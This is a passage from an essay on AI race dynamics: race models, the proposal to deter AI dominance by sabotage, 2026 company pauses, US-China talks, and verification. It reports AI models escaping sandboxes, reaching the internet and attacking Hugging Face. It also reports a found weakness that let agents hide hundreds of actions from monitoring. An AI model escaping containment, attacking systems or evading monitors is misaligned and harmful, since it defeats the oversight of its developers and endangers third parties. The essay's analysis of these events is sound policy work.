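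If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and the size of its lead determines how careful it is. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The leader can set its safety level at 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because the other team could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's point about comfortable leads.

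Applying the formulas to four cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether they are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case.

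Two of these four cases have no risk when nobody knows who is ahead, even though the teams are still competing. So the model implies that rivals will cut corners under some conditions, not that they must race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest changing those conditions by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. But the model leaves out the choice that matters most here, whether to build the AI at all, because somebody always builds it and no team can decline to. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the danger.

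*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) models states racing to use a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster affecting them all. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. In this one, races can be more or less decisive, and a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. The paper also examines what happens when states learn about each other's capabilities. They compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close, so revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. On this view, news that OpenAI had matched Anthropic's best hacking model in sixteen days would increase the pressure on both companies, while news that a rival was a year behind would relieve it.

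In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. By contrast, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is fairly weak or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. The experiment's participants had no armies or shareholders, so their choices are better evidence that being behind tempts people to develop unsafely than of what China or Google would do.

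### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

A state that is losing a race can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI projects if it saw that the rival was about to gain lasting dominance through them. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. Since each great power could do this to the others, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described the situation. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data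 centres far from cities. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it and respond.

The proposal undercuts the claim that a state has to race, since a government that can sabotage its rival's project does not need to match it. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, and the punishment is so severe that its timing hardly matters. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes, so it is closer to Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor, after which Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme.

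Even if AI dominance is decisive, so that a preventive strike could avert enormous harm, the strike may not be worthwhile. It may not lower the rival's chance of success by much, because a developer can keep copies of its models in several places, and its staff keep what they have learned when a data centre is destroyed. A strike could also be very dangerous, because the most likely rivals have nuclear weapons.

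Critics of the proposal have mainly questioned whether a state could detect a rival's bid for dominance in advance. Satellites can spot a large new data centre but not a better training method, and AI systems that speed up AI research could produce a leap inside buildings that rivals have watched for years. A state with a low threshold for attack may bomb a commercial project by mistake, while one with a high threshold may attack too late. A defender of the proposal can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, since a government might abandon a bid that had even a fair chance of provoking an attack. That is reasonable for an open bid, but the threat of attack also gives a government that still wants dominance a reason to hide its work.

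### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to coordinate later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow the pace alone.

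Three weeks later, on 18 August, one company, OpenAI, announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used to test it (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules.

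OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. It fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

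Anthropic's delay had a different cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better safeguards before starting pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic had postponed that stage for its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

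| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did | Restraint or statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,224 employees | Asked Washington to help develop tools for pacing AI | Statement |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some frontier training | Restraint, after an incident |
| 12 September | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Endorsed a slower pace | Statement |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training for 11 days | Restraint, after an incident |
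| 29 September | Leading developers and Trump | Signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" | Promise without enforcement |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship | Restraint, partial |
| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Statement |

OpenAI lost time by pausing, but it paused to fix problems it had found and meant to resume as soon as it had fixed them. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it and no rival had promised to wait. Six weeks was not a trivial delay, given that OpenAI had needed only sixteen days to match Mythos Preview in April. But it was only a postponement, and the public has to take Anthropic's word for most of it.

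These three decisions disprove the claim that no company can stop, if stopping means a pause of a few weeks. A defender could reply that the claim is about months or years, and no leading developer has tried stopping for that long. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

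In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic is part of the problem. It aims to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its speed also encourages them to hurry, and he notes that it could set an example from second place. Some also suspect a financial motive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares eleven days before the November essay, in which Amodei's proposals included compulsory audits and a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). He may be right about who would benefit, but a rule that suits large companies can also make their models safer.

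The law may make it easier for companies to slow down separately than together. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the endorsements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between the companies. The governments that negotiated over nuclear weapons faced no similar obstacle.

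### What the governments did

Trump rejected the slowdown in September. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). This was a shift for China, which, according to Alberto, had first dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China down.

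The US government has not always put speed first. In the summer of 2026, its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). The government was willing to hold back particular products that alarmed officials, but it would not agree to hold back American development as a whole.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). In November they added that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These agreements don't limit what either country may build. The United States had tightened its controls on chips for China days before the Shenzhen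 meeting, which produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

How much American companies can slow down if China does not depends on the size of their lead. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The best Chinese open-weight models trailed in cyber skills by four to seven months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, American companies could not delay by a year and stay ahead. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by denying China chips and preventing it from copying American models. Chinese progress might also slow if there were less American progress to learn from. Otherwise, gaining the extra year or two would require China's agreement.

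*The IAEA Solution* uses a mathematical model to examine a bargain that such an agreement might follow. The lagging country gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. When supremacy is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American official, said at a panel discussion that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept second place in exchange for help.

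### Checking an agreement

The companies' main proposal for verification is to use what Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An early trial suggests it can work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

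OpenAI let these reviewers in, but a rival government would be much less willing to give foreign inspectors the same access. They might learn how to copy or sabotage its best models, just as nuclear inspectors might learn which sites to attack. Governments could monitor the chips instead. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check these records against the developer's account of its training, and governments would track chip sales to make sure nobody had a large hidden stock. This might reveal a forbidden training run without making the model public. But somebody would have to build the system into the chips, and it would reveal little about the use of chips already sold.

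Musk's suggestion that companies keep new capabilities from the public would make it harder to check whether rivals are honoring an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have made such an agreement but can see each other's progress only when they release something. A longer delay before release lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. A company that withholds its best model for eight months may well be protecting the public, but its rivals can't tell whether it has kept the agreement.

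Even the incident channel would require rules on what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite before they agreed to limit them, but in 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had a comparable way to count dangerous AI models.

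### How far the nuclear record applies

Matthijs Maas argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that nuclear history shows that the spread of a weapon and a race to build it are not inevitable, and that small communities of experts can help bring about arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine because he saw it as a general-purpose technology with many military uses, not a weapon in itself. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but no treaty has ever confined engines to so few.

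Horowitz's comparison is more accurate for AI in general, and Maas's for a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, which a government could try to restrict separately. But one model may have both general abilities and the dangerous one. One of the better explanations of nuclear restraint also implies less restraint with AI, because AI has commercial value. In Solingen's account, export-minded governments gave up the bomb because it threatened their economic growth, but the same governments would expect AI to increase that growth.

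AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies do most of the development. Governments started and paid for the nuclear programmes, and scientists often lobbied for them. In 2026 the people building the most capable AI asked the American government to slow them down, and it declined. Companies also have no territory to defend. If OpenAI lost to Anthropic, it would lose money and influence, which in the race model counts as much lower enmity than that between hostile states. Companies should therefore find it easier than states to hold back, unless they see themselves as representing their countries.

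Physical differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, as enrichment plants are, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much fissile material as it did decades ago. Anyone who has a model's file can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium, so a single theft or open release can undo years of restraint by everybody else.

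AI developers have a reason for restraint that nuclear states did not. A state that built a bomb had to fear accidents and its enemies' response, but not that the bomb would escape the laboratory and act by itself. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. If more capable systems did something similar on a larger scale, their developer could be among the first victims, so even a selfish developer has reason to be cautious. OpenAI gave this reason for both of its pauses. But the danger can restrain only developers and governments that believe in it, and a rival that doubts it may see their caution as a chance to get ahead.
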